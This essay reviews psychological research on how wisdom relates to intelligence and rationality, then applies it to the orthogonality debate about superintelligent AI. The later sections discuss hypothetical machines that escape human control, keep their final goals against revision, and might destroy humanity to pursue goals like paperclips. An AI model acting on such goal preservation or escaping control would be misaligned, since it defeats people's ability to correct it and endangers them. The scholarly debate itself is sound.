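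Glück and Weststrate judge behavior by its quality, not its results. If Elena carefully arranged the sale to Tom and the pharmacy then failed because of a flood, she would still have acted wisely. But when people describe their own wise actions, nearly all their stories end well.

The strongest evidence that the theories overlap comes from interviews. Participants took four wisdom tests and were interviewed about difficult events in their lives. The tests mostly correlated at less than .30. Raters then scored the interviews by the criteria of four theories, and these scores correlated at .70 to .80. For example, the Berlin test and Ardelt's questionnaire correlated at .25, but the interview scores based on the same two theories correlated at .72. Students also rated the interviews using their own idea of wisdom, and their ratings correlated with all four sets of scores at more than .60.

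Glück and Weststrate conclude that the theories describe much the same quality and that the differences lie in the tests. They may be right, but all the ratings were based on the same interviews. A thoughtful, well-told story could impress every rater whatever criteria they used, just as likable teachers get high marks for both intelligence and voice.

Glück and Weststrate also counted how many components of their model each pair of tests shares. Pairs that shared more components tended to correlate more highly, with a rank correlation of .78. This fits the idea that each test captures a different part of wisdom. But the result is based on only ten pairs of tests, and they decided themselves which components each test contains.

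Their model treats concern for others as necessary for two reasons. First, they define wise behavior as aiming at a common good, so Martin cannot behave wisely however well he thinks. Second, they claim that people who don't care about others can't make full use of their knowledge when a situation becomes difficult. Only the second is an empirical claim, and Martin's case challenges it. He is curious, patient and calm while he deceives his aunt, and his selfishness doesn't seem to interfere with his thinking.

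Glück and Weststrate acknowledge that nobody has tested some parts of the model directly. They suggest comparing how people with high and low wisdom scores deal with real problems, or observing how people handle virtual ones. Earlier studies they report found low or zero correlations between tests that emphasize wise thinking and tests that emphasize traits such as compassion, which gives little reason to expect that knowledge and good character always come together.

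## How closely wisdom goes with intelligence and rationality

Intelligent people have some advantages in becoming wise, because they can learn more from the same experience and keep more of a complicated problem in mind. But intelligence doesn't obviously make anyone more compassionate, more willing to compromise or quicker to admit uncertainty. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, therefore expected a small positive correlation between intelligence and wisdom. Laypeople may expect a larger one, since the readers of Sternberg's invented letters of recommendation hardly distinguished the two.

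### Berlin scores and 33 other measures

In 1997 Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes examined whether a high score on the Berlin test, in which raters score spoken advice about life problems, is merely a sign of intelligence or of a certain personality. They gave 125 adults three dilemmas and 33 scales measuring intelligence, personality, and qualities that lie between the two, such as creativity and thinking styles. Thinking styles are people's preferred ways of using their abilities. For example, one person may like to compare opposing arguments, while an equally able person likes to apply a settled rule.

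Like several later studies, this study found that wisdom scores correlated more closely with crystallized than with fluid intelligence. Glück and colleagues report that Berlin researchers have also found correlations between wisdom scores and openness to experience, creativity and thinking styles. If wisdom depends partly on thinking styles, it resembles rationality in Stanovich's theory, which depends on how people use their abilities as well as on how much ability they have.

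A sample of 125 is too small to measure such relations precisely. If it produces a correlation of .25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .41. With 33 scales, one or two would probably reach statistical significance by chance even if none were related to wisdom.

### The average across 17 samples

Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by combining 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence, from 17 samples, in a meta-analysis. About 40% of the correlations came from unpublished work, and the average was the same in published and unpublished studies, so journals' preference for striking results probably didn't distort the overall average.

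| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures with all intelligence measures | .12 | .06 to .17 |
| Performance measures of wisdom with intelligence | .15 | .09 to .21 |
| Self-report measures of wisdom with intelligence | .03 | −.05 to .11 |
| Berlin test with intelligence | .22 | .17 to .28 |
| Bremen test of personal wisdom with intelligence | .08 | −.03 to .19 |
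| Grossmann's rater-scored wise reasoning with intelligence | .05 | −.01 to .11 |
| All wisdom measures with crystallized intelligence | .21 | .15 to .28 |
| All wisdom measures with fluid intelligence | .07 | .00 to .13 |

The overall correlation of .12 corresponds to about 1% shared variance, but it averages over tests with quite different results. Chance differences between samples account for only 23% of the variation among the 56 correlations. The Berlin test is the only wisdom measure whose correlation with intelligence is clearly above zero.

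Dong and colleagues predicted that performance measures would correlate more closely with intelligence than questionnaires would, because performance measures and intelligence tests both require people's best effort. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Bremen test and Grossmann's task also require effort. Another likely reason is that two of the five Berlin criteria assess knowledge about life, and tests of crystallized intelligence also measure knowledge.

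In the meta-analysis, scores on tests of general intelligence correlated only .03 with wisdom. This is puzzling because these tests combine fluid and crystallized questions, so the correlation should fall between .07 and .21. Researchers may have used general tests mostly alongside wisdom measures that have little to do with intelligence. Dong and colleagues had too few studies to examine the type of intelligence and the type of wisdom measure together, so the difference between .21 and .07 may also partly reflect which wisdom tests the studies used.

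#### Openness compared with intelligence

Openness to experience, the personality trait of being curious and receptive to new ideas, correlated with wisdom at .29, more than twice as strongly as intelligence did. This difference appeared mainly when wisdom was measured by questionnaire, where the correlation with openness was .34. Performance measures of wisdom correlated almost equally with openness (.18) and intelligence (.15), as did the Berlin test (.21 and .22).

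The questionnaire results are also partly circular. The highest correlation with openness, .45, is for Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, which counts openness as one of the five components of wisdom. Some of its items, about interest in books, art and unfamiliar food, resemble those on a personality questionnaire.

Wisdom's correlation with agreeableness, the trait of being kind and cooperative, differed even more between the two kinds of measure. It was .28 for questionnaires and .04 for performance measures. The low correlation for performance measures fits the earlier Austrian finding that Berlin scores were unrelated to empathic concern.

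#### Highly intelligent people with ordinary wisdom

If intelligence and wisdom scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation of .22 for the Berlin test implies that people with an IQ of 130 would average 0.44 standard deviations above the mean in wisdom. Their wisdom scores would still vary almost as much as those of the whole population, so some of them would score low.

About a third of these highly intelligent people would therefore give less wise answers than the average person. About one in eighteen would be at least two standard deviations above average in wisdom, compared with one in forty-four of the whole population. High intelligence makes exceptional wisdom more likely, but most people with one of these traits don't have the other.

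### Questionnaires and intelligence

The average correlation of .03 for self-reported wisdom suggests that people who describe themselves as wise are no more intelligent than others. *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults* (2022) reports a similar result for 141 people in San Francisco, whose average age was 76. Self-reported wisdom correlated at .02 with processing speed and .18 with executive functioning, which includes planning and controlling attention. The second correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex and education. They concluded that fluid intelligence explains less than 5% of the variance in wisdom.

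That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts random error in the questionnaire as wisdom independent of intelligence. The confidence interval for executive functioning reached .34, which would correspond to a shared variance of 11%. The study also measured only how people described themselves, not how wisely they reason or act.

Some wisdom questionnaires correlate with crystallized intelligence. For a thesis on wisdom scales, Leeman gave 457 people aged 16 to 87 short versions of Webster's questionnaire and Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. The short Ardelt scale correlated at .34 with crystallized intelligence, no lower than its correlation with the short Webster scale, so it fails Campbell and Fiske's standard for discriminant validity.

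The wording of the full Ardelt scale may explain this, because every statement on its cognitive dimension describes an unwise attitude, such as the belief that almost all people are either honest or crooked. Educated people may reject such a statement because they have thought about human nature, or because they recognize it as a crude generalization that they are supposed to reject.

### How much higher the true correlation could be

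Because the tests are not perfectly reliable, the true relation between intelligence and the wisdom that the Berlin test measures is probably closer than .22. The size of the correction depends on which inconsistencies count as error. In the Austrian study by Glück and colleagues, the total Berlin score had a reliability of .85. If the intelligence test has a reliability of .90, Spearman's formula gives:

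.22 / √(.85 × .90) ≈ .25

But the .85 reflects only how well raters agreed about the same transcripts. People may also give better answers on one day than on another. The lowest correlation between Berlin scores a year apart was .65, and using that figure as the reliability raises the corrected correlation to .29.

A more drastic correction treats disagreement between wisdom tests as measurement error. Dong and colleagues report that these tests usually correlate with one another at .20 to .40. Suppose they correlate at .30, solely because each reflects the same underlying wisdom equally well. Each test would then correlate with that wisdom at √.30, or about .55. Dividing the .22 correlation between wisdom and intelligence scores by .55, and by √.90 to correct for error in the intelligence test, gives .42.

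| What counts as error in the wisdom score | Corrected correlation | Share of people with an IQ of 130 who are below average in wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the observed correlation) | .22 | 33% |
| Disagreement between raters | .25 | 30% |
| Changes over a year as well | .29 | 27% |
| Disagreement between wisdom tests | .42 | 18% |

The .42 is best regarded as an upper estimate. It assumes that the Berlin test correlates with intelligence only because wisdom does, and that all the wisdom tests are meant to measure the same quality. If both assumptions held, the other tests should give a similar figure, but the same calculation gives only .23 with the average correlation for all wisdom measures (.12), and almost nothing with the average for questionnaires. Even .42 is below the .54 correlation that Burgoyne and colleagues found between intelligence and rationality as latent variables.

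#### Samples

Range restriction may also have lowered the correlation, because volunteers who agree to talk for an hour about life problems probably vary less in intelligence than the general population. If the spread in the samples was 80% of the population's, correcting for this would raise a correlation of .29 to about .35. This correction is not established, however, because some of the studies recruited participants from random samples of ordinary residents.

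Most of the samples came from Europe and North America. Grossmann's interviews with 225 Americans and 186 Japanese adults suggest that the relation between intelligence and wisdom can differ elsewhere. Crystallized intelligence correlated with wise reasoning at .28 among the Americans and .16 among the Japanese. Processing speed, a part of fluid intelligence, correlated with it at −.10 among the Americans (not significant) and .16 among the Japanese.

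Age can explain the difference in sign. Older people in both countries thought more slowly. Older Americans also reasoned much more wisely than younger ones, so slower Americans tended to reason more wisely. In Japan, wise reasoning had almost no relation to age, and faster thinkers reasoned slightly more wisely. Fluid intelligence and wise reasoning may therefore have a small positive relation among people of the same age, even when their average correlation is near zero.

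#### Verbal skill

Part of the correlation between crystallized intelligence and Berlin scores could arise because raters give articulate speakers higher scores. Suppose vocabulary correlated at .50 with how fluently people speak, and fluency at .40 with the raters' scores. That alone would produce a correlation of .20 between vocabulary and the scores (.50 × .40), even if people with large vocabularies understood life no better than anyone else.

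In Grossmann's Japanese interviews, people who talked longer scored higher on considering other perspectives (.29) and on predicting several possible outcomes (.24). He adjusted for length before comparing groups. This may also have removed some real differences in wisdom, because describing three people's points of view takes more sentences than describing one person's.

The Austrian wisdom nominees provide a partial check, since their nominators had not seen any transcripts. Glück and colleagues found that the nominees had larger vocabularies than the comparison group but did no better on a test of abstract reasoning. So people outside the laboratory also associate wisdom with verbal knowledge, though the nominators may also have been impressed by eloquence. A better test would have an editor rewrite every Berlin answer in the same plain style, without changing its content, before the raters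 see it.

#### What a low correlation cannot show

Unreliable measurement and range restriction probably make the correlation of .22 with intelligence too low, while verbal skill may make it too high. This evidence doesn't suggest that the Berlin test is merely another intelligence test, but it also doesn't show that the test measures wisdom. Scores for neat handwriting would also correlate weakly with intelligence without measuring wisdom.

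A wisdom test should also correlate with other wisdom tests, but the Berlin test does so only weakly. Its correlations with three wisdom questionnaires (.23 to .30) are hardly higher than its correlation with intelligence (.22). Differences in method may partly explain this. The Berlin test scores interviews, which are very different from questionnaires, and such differences tend to lower correlations. Intelligence tests are more like the Berlin test in that both require effort. Still, the evidence that wisdom is a single measurable quality is much weaker than the evidence that it is distinct from intelligence.

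### What wise reasoning predicts

Two qualities can also be distinguished by what they predict. In *A route to well-being*, Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013) compared what intelligence and wise reasoning, as scored by raters, predict in a random sample of Americans.

People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, felt fewer negative emotions and brooded less. They also used more positive words when they spoke and tended to live longer. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being. Wise reasoning was still related to well-being after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, socioeconomic factors and several personality traits, so it seems to predict something that verbal ability does not. Ritchie had demanded this kind of incremental validity from rationality tests.

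The effects were modest. In Grossmann's American data, a person one standard deviation higher in wise reasoning was on average about 0.17 standard deviations higher in life satisfaction, 0.25 higher in relationship quality and 0.33 lower in brooding. Wise reasoners didn't report more positive emotions than others.

Wise reasoning may prevent quarrels and regrets, but people whose lives are going well may also find it easier to reason wisely. A happy marriage, for example, might make it easier for someone to be fair to both sides of an imaginary conflict. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow people over time or train some of them to reason more wisely and see whether their lives improve.

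The meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues makes the relation itself less certain. For the same rater-scored task, they found an average correlation of −.01 with hedonic well-being (pleasant and unpleasant feelings as well as life satisfaction), with a confidence interval from −.16 to .14. For life satisfaction alone, the average was .12, but the interval ran from −.12 to .36, so the correlation could be zero or twice what Grossmann found.

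Wisdom questionnaires correlate much more strongly with hedonic well-being, at .33. However, people who think well of themselves and their lives may give favorable answers to both sets of questions. Dong and colleagues found no sign that the wish to make a good impression explained the questionnaires' correlations with personality traits, but they had few studies for that check and did not run it for well-being.

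Grossmann's scoring has some independent support. He asked 141 wisdom researchers and professionals to rank four answers to the same story without seeing the scores. They generally ranked the high-scoring answers as wiser, but not for a story about a conflict between spouses. So the task probably measures something that experts recognize as wisdom, even if its benefits remain uncertain.

### Whether wisdom requires some intelligence

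People may need a certain amount of intelligence to be wise even if the two are only weakly correlated. If vocabulary is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, a plot of several hundred people, with vocabulary on the horizontal axis and wisdom on the vertical axis, will form a triangle. People with small vocabularies will all have low wisdom scores, while people with large vocabularies will have scores from low to high, so the upper left corner will be empty. The correlation may be quite small because so many people with large vocabularies are unwise.

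In *Intelligence and wisdom*, Glück and Scherpf (2022) looked for such triangles with necessary-condition analysis, which draws a line along the upper edge of the points on a scatterplot and measures how much of the plot above it is empty. A large empty corner suggests that few or no people reach a high level of one quality without a certain level of the other.

In the first sample, 318 adolescents, younger adults and older adults took the Berlin test and tests of crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence was a necessary condition for wisdom in all three age groups. Fluid intelligence was necessary only in adolescents and younger adults below a certain level of intelligence. Above that level, fluid intelligence apparently no longer limits how wise a person can be.

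The second sample consisted of 155 people aged 23 to 90, who completed four measures of wisdom. Crystallized intelligence was again necessary but not sufficient for wisdom on performance measures. Fluid intelligence may also be necessary in advanced old age, when many people have lost a good deal of it. Self-reported wisdom did not show this necessary-but-not-sufficient pattern. It was unrelated to fluid intelligence and correlated moderately with crystallized intelligence.

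Dong and colleagues also cite research by Dong and Fournier to support the idea that intelligence is necessary for wisdom. If it is, the bivariate normal model has the wrong shape for the data and would overestimate how many people with very low intelligence are wise, though it may still be a reasonable guide to the average.

#### Other explanations for the empty corner

An ordinary correlation also leaves the upper left corner of the plot rather empty, especially in a small sample. With a correlation of .22 and 318 people, the bivariate normal model predicts that only one or two people will be at least one standard deviation below average in intelligence and at least one and a half above average in wisdom. About six will be that high in wisdom and at least one standard deviation above average in intelligence. If the one or two don't volunteer, the plot will look as though intelligence were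 necessary for wisdom. Finding the pattern in several groups makes chance a less likely explanation, but the groups were small.

The requirement could also come from the test itself, which favors people who put their reasons into words. The triangle doesn't appear with questionnaires, which fits this explanation but also fits the view that questionnaires measure wisdom badly.

Researchers could test these explanations by having observers judge how people with small vocabularies handle a realistic conflict. If none of them acted wisely, the case that wisdom requires intelligence would be much stronger. For now, the evidence shows that people rarely do very well on spoken wisdom tests without fairly good verbal knowledge. It doesn't show how much intelligence a person needs to live wisely, or that wisdom is impossible without intelligence.

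### Wisdom and rationality

There is little direct evidence on how wisdom relates to rationality. The correlates of wisdom that Dong and colleagues analyzed include intelligence, personality traits, narcissism, self-esteem and well-being, but no test of rational thinking. Researchers have studied how wisdom and rationality each relate to intelligence, but we can infer little from those findings about the relationship between wisdom and rationality.

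Suppose that intelligence correlates with wisdom at .22 and with rationality at .54. If intelligence were the only thing that connected wisdom and rationality, they would correlate at .22 × .54, or about .12. But they may also have other causes in common, or causes that work in opposite directions. The lowest and highest correlations that are mathematically possible are:

(.22 × .54) ± √[(1 − .22²)(1 − .54²)] ≈ .12 ± .82

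Given how each correlates with intelligence, wisdom and rationality could therefore correlate with each other at anything from −.70 to .94. The formula allows a strongly negative correlation, though one is hard to believe.

There are reasons to expect a figure above .12. Openness to experience correlates with most wisdom measures, and Berlin scores correlate with thinking styles. Some qualities that wisdom researchers look for also resemble what Stanovich calls rational thinking dispositions. Wise reasoners recognize the limits of their knowledge, much as actively open-minded thinkers consider evidence that contradicts their opinions. Someone who manages uncertainty well is presumably not badly overconfident.

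This evidence is only indirect. A person can be open to experience, in that they love unfamiliar music and travel, and still ignore arguments against their political party. If a questionnaire on wise reasoning correlated highly with one on open-minded thinking, that might be because they contain similar questions, which would be another example of the jangle fallacy.

Myside bias would make a more informative comparison, because in several studies more intelligent people showed almost as much of it as others. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to sell their late mother's house. Wise reasoning includes seeing why the other sister wants to keep it. Avoiding myside bias means applying the same standard to a favorable estimate of the house's value as to an unfavorable one. Someone who is good at seeing the other person's reasons should probably be better at judging the estimates evenly,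 but one sister might fully understand the other's grief and still believe only the estate agent who agrees with her.

Other parts of rationality may have little to do with wisdom. Knowing how to combine a base rate with a test result helps a doctor explain a diagnosis, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to tell a frightened patient. The overlap could also be limited because rationality tests mostly take goals as given, while many researchers hold that wisdom requires good aims.

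To measure properly how wisdom relates to rationality, researchers could give several hundred adults the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a full set of intelligence tests, and at least two performance measures of wisdom with several problems each. They would then need to check whether people who reason wisely make fewer errors than equally intelligent people who don't. If the correlation between wisdom and rationality were about .12 and disappeared after controlling for intelligence, the two would have little in common beyond intelligence. If it were closer to .50, the researchers could check which subtests produced it, since a link with myside bias would mean something different from a link with financial knowledge.

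## Does high capability imply wisdom? The arguments about AI

In people, high intelligence makes wisdom somewhat more likely but does not guarantee it. This human evidence is not enough to conclude that a machine far more capable than any human would also be a better judge of which goals are worth pursuing. Nor is it enough to conclude that a highly capable machine could easily be unwise, even though clever people often are.

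### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the view that capability does not bring good goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. His examples include brilliant machines whose only final goal is to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible.

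The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is closer to what psychologists call instrumental rationality, plus the accurate beliefs that good planning requires, than to what IQ tests measure. A professor with a very high IQ who keeps gambling away money she wants to save is not very intelligent in this sense. The closest human counterpart to Bostrom's thesis is therefore the relation between wisdom and rationality. Hardly anyone has measured that relation, because psychologists have mostly compared wisdom with scores on ability tests.

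The definition also makes the thesis easier to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning for the ends he has. Someone who insists that a truly intelligent being would never care only about paperclips is using a broader concept of intelligence, like Baron's and Sternberg's, but changing the definition would not make the paperclip machine any less powerful.

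### The argument that capability brings wisdom

The case against Bostrom has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would greatly outperform humans in virtually every cognitive domain.
2. Judging which ends are worth pursuing is a cognitive domain.
3. A superintelligence would therefore judge ends better than humans do.
4. It would act on that judgment.

The first step roughly matches Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he also accepted the third step, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step.

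#### Müller and Cannon's version

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal.

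They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It can beat any human, but it threatens nobody because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could play better if it took over the world's electricity supply.

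Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I can win if I rob a bank and bribe my opponent", but not "Some things are more important than my winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a system that can think so far beyond the game should also be able to ask whether winning justifies such measures. People who grow up with strange goals can reflect on them and change them, so one would expect a more capable mind to be able to do the same.

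Müller and Cannon argue that anyone who thinks a superintelligence could have arbitrary goals must explain why it would not revise them. This falls short of the full four-step argument because they do not claim to have shown that a superintelligence would be good. They acknowledge that it might see what is right but have no motivation to do it.

#### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely change them. Suppose a machine that maximizes paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

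Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and expects it in agents with almost any final goal, though it has exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a machine that values only paperclips meets a more powerful machine, which threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine agrees only because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

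Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon's line is less arbitrary than it looks. A superintelligence could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but its conclusion would depend on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false, and intelligent minds are better at rejecting false statements. If it means "reduces the world's pleasure or increases its suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because its goal has nothing to do with pleasure or suffering.

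The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the thesis in a similar way in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). He argues that the thesis allows a superintelligence to know which goals are morally right but, in most situations, have no reason to adopt them. Someone whose only goal is that their football team win has a reason not to become a fan of the other team, because they might then help the other team win. They could understand every argument for switching and still have no reason of their own to do so.

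These replies assume an agent with stable final goals by which it judges everything, including proposals to change them. People are rarely like that. In Stanovich's example, John wants to smoke but wishes he didn't, so he has a reason of his own to change what he wants. Bostrom allows for such cases, since an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate. A machine with preferences about its own preferences could therefore revise its goals after reflection. But people can also examine their desires, find that they agree and still have terrible aims, like the would-be dictator who is glad to want power. Müller and Cannon have good grounds for thinking that a very capable machine could question its goals, but they give much less reason to expect that the questioning would end well.

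#### If there are moral facts

The four-step argument would be much stronger if three further claims were true:

- Some moral statements are objectively true.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that all three are true, but he admits that if they are, most of his reply fails. Even the idea of a stable goal to make paperclips would then be in doubt, so he concedes that his defense is slightly circular.

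Bostrom thinks that orthogonality could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an online essay, argues instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. Both positions have some merit because they concern different kinds of machine. Bostrom's answer works for a machine that is intelligent in his sense, but not for one that outperforms humans at everything, since that machine would also understand moral facts better than humans do.

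Humans might not be safe even if a superintelligence acted on the true morality. Häggström cites a case from one of Bostrom's books in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### How the four steps fare against the human evidence

The first step is true by definition, but the definition assumes that mental abilities go together. In people they all correlate, so someone who is outstanding at most of them is probably good at the rest. Machines need not follow this pattern, as chess programs show. We could refuse to call a machine superintelligent unless it also judged ends well. That would make the third step true by definition too, but it would not reduce the danger from a machine that surpassed everyone in science, persuasion and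 war while judging ends badly.

The Berlin group's theory supports the second step, because it treats wisdom as expertise that includes knowing how to weigh goals. If that is right, judging goals depends partly on knowledge, and a machine could have a vast amount of it. But researchers have no outside criterion for wisdom, so a machine could become better than people at judging goals without people being able to tell.

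The third step is plausible for the part of wisdom that consists of knowledge, since people with more verbal knowledge tend to do better on wisdom tests. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But this is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. Einstein and many of the others who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they did not need unusual insight to oppose Hitler. Also, two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis.

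Human evidence counts most clearly against the fourth step. People reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own. Berlin scores are only weakly related to how wisely people describe difficult events in their own lives. Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020) add in *Beyond artificial intelligence* that people with damage to certain brain areas can lose their wisdom without a drop in IQ. Their example is Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railroad foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain.

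A more capable machine might do better than the marriage counselor who can't follow her own advice, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes carrying out plans. It would not have that advantage over Martin, the adviser who manipulates his aunt, because his plans already work very well.

#### Two definitions of wisdom

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on what "wise" means. If wisdom is knowledge and judgment about life, as in the Berlin test, a sufficiently capable machine would probably be wise. But it might use its wisdom as Martin does, so a wise machine would not necessarily be safe.

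If wisdom includes good ends, as Sternberg and Ardelt hold, a wise machine would by definition pursue good ends. But capability would not then guarantee wisdom, because a machine could have all the knowledge and skill and still lack good ends. An optimist might define wisdom as knowledge and skill to argue that a superintelligence would be wise, then define it as including good ends to argue that we could trust the machine. That would be a jingle fallacy, which treats two different qualities as the same because they share a name.

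### From clever fools to unwise machines

Jeste and colleagues draw the opposite inference. They argue that, in people, wisdom differs from intelligence in its definition, tests, biology and course over a lifetime, and conclude that technology needs "artificial wisdom" as well as artificial intelligence. Their advice may be sound, but the human findings do not show that a capable machine would be unwise without special efforts. Some of the separation also comes from their definition of wisdom, which includes compassion and altruism.

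Berlin wisdom scores and intelligence are not independent, since their correlation is clearly above zero. But we can't use that correlation to predict the wisdom of a machine far more intelligent than anyone in the data, because the relation may level off long before that point. With a correlation of .22, a straight-line prediction for a machine ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be a wisdom score 2.2 standard deviations above average, higher than about 99% of people. Predicting that the machine would have only ordinary wisdom goes just as far beyond the data.

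Correlations also cannot show how important something is if everybody has it. Every chess player needs a beating heart, but having one doesn't correlate with skill because all players have one. Nearly everyone was cared for as a child, feels some sympathy, and dislikes being hated. These shared experiences and drives may account for most of the decency that clever and less clever people have in common. If so, differences in intelligence would explain little of the variation in wisdom among people, and a machine without those drives could be far less wise than any person. A machine that acquired them might be about as decent as we are.

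A correlation within one species describes differences among very similar minds. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Psychologists have measured how wisdom varies among humans, and it may vary differently among other kinds of minds.

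Before applying a finding about people to machines, we would need to know what causes it. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness. An agent might find that kindness serves its other goals, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge all three insufficient, or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. The first probably operates in people, since a clever person can see that cheating friends and colleagues tends to end badly. But it depends on others being able to retaliate, which humans could hardly do against a much more powerful machine.

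Psychology's more useful contribution is its examples of people who understand others very well but do not care about them. These cases show that moral understanding can exist without moral motivation in at least one kind of mind, which makes it harder to argue that the two must go together in every kind.

### "Must be wise" and "tends to be wise"

Among humans, one intelligent but foolish person is enough to disprove the claim that intelligent people must be wise. But intelligent people can still tend to be wiser than others, however many of them are foolish, as long as foolishness is more common among unintelligent people.

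Someone who believes capability guarantees wisdom could reply that clever fools are clever only by human standards, and that wisdom becomes unavoidable at some level of capability no human has reached. No fact about people could refute this or directly confirm it, so the case for it has to rest on arguments like the tall order.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two readings of the orthogonality thesis. On the weaker reading, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any motivation. On the stronger one, such an agent is almost equally likely to have any motivation. The weaker reading doesn't support the stronger one. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack nearly always comes in the same order because of how the factory makes it. The goals of a future machine would likewise depend on how people build and train it.

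Häggström describes some positions between orthogonality and the tall order, an idea he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goal might change over time before it settles. If orthogonality holds, the final goal could be almost anything, and if the tall order holds, it would be the true morality. But there could also be a limited number of possible final goals, some good for humans and some disastrous. Developers would then have to make sure that a machine starts close enough to a good one.

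A tendency toward wisdom might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligences would tend to be wise if 95 out of 100 possible ones were, but building one would still be a terrible gamble. Häggström similarly argues that the chance that the tall order is true lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at somewhere around 10%.

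### Whether intelligence and values can be pulled apart

So far both sides have treated intelligence and goals as two things that might or might not go together. Some researchers reject this view because they think no real intelligence could work without values.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) argues that human intelligence strongly integrates emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that pure rationality could exist apart from them. Bostrom's paperclip machine would have superhuman intelligence and a computer's speed and precision but lack basic common sense, and she sees no reason to think such a machine is possible.

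Damasio's patients partly support her view, since brain damage left them unable to manage their lives. But they kept their test scores, so at least some abilities survive without normal emotions. Humans' way of combining these qualities also may not be the only one, just as airplanes fly without the feathers or flapping that birds use. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models now answer questions on almost any subject much as a human expert would. They do this without bodies or hunger, which weakens the case that intelligence requires a humanlike makeup.

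Heylighen nonetheless agrees with Mitchell that intelligence and values belong together, and he gives a more specific reason. No agent can examine every possible course of action. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent in the real world has far more options and needs some way to ignore nearly all of them, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem. Animals do much of this filtering through their values. For instance, an animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to work out whether the berry is poisonous.

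Heylighen argues that language models acquire such filters from human writing, learning people's values together with their knowledge. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it looks for plausible next steps, and nothing in its training makes human flesh a plausible raw material. Forcing a model to judge everything by the number of paperclips would remove the filters that make it intelligent. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

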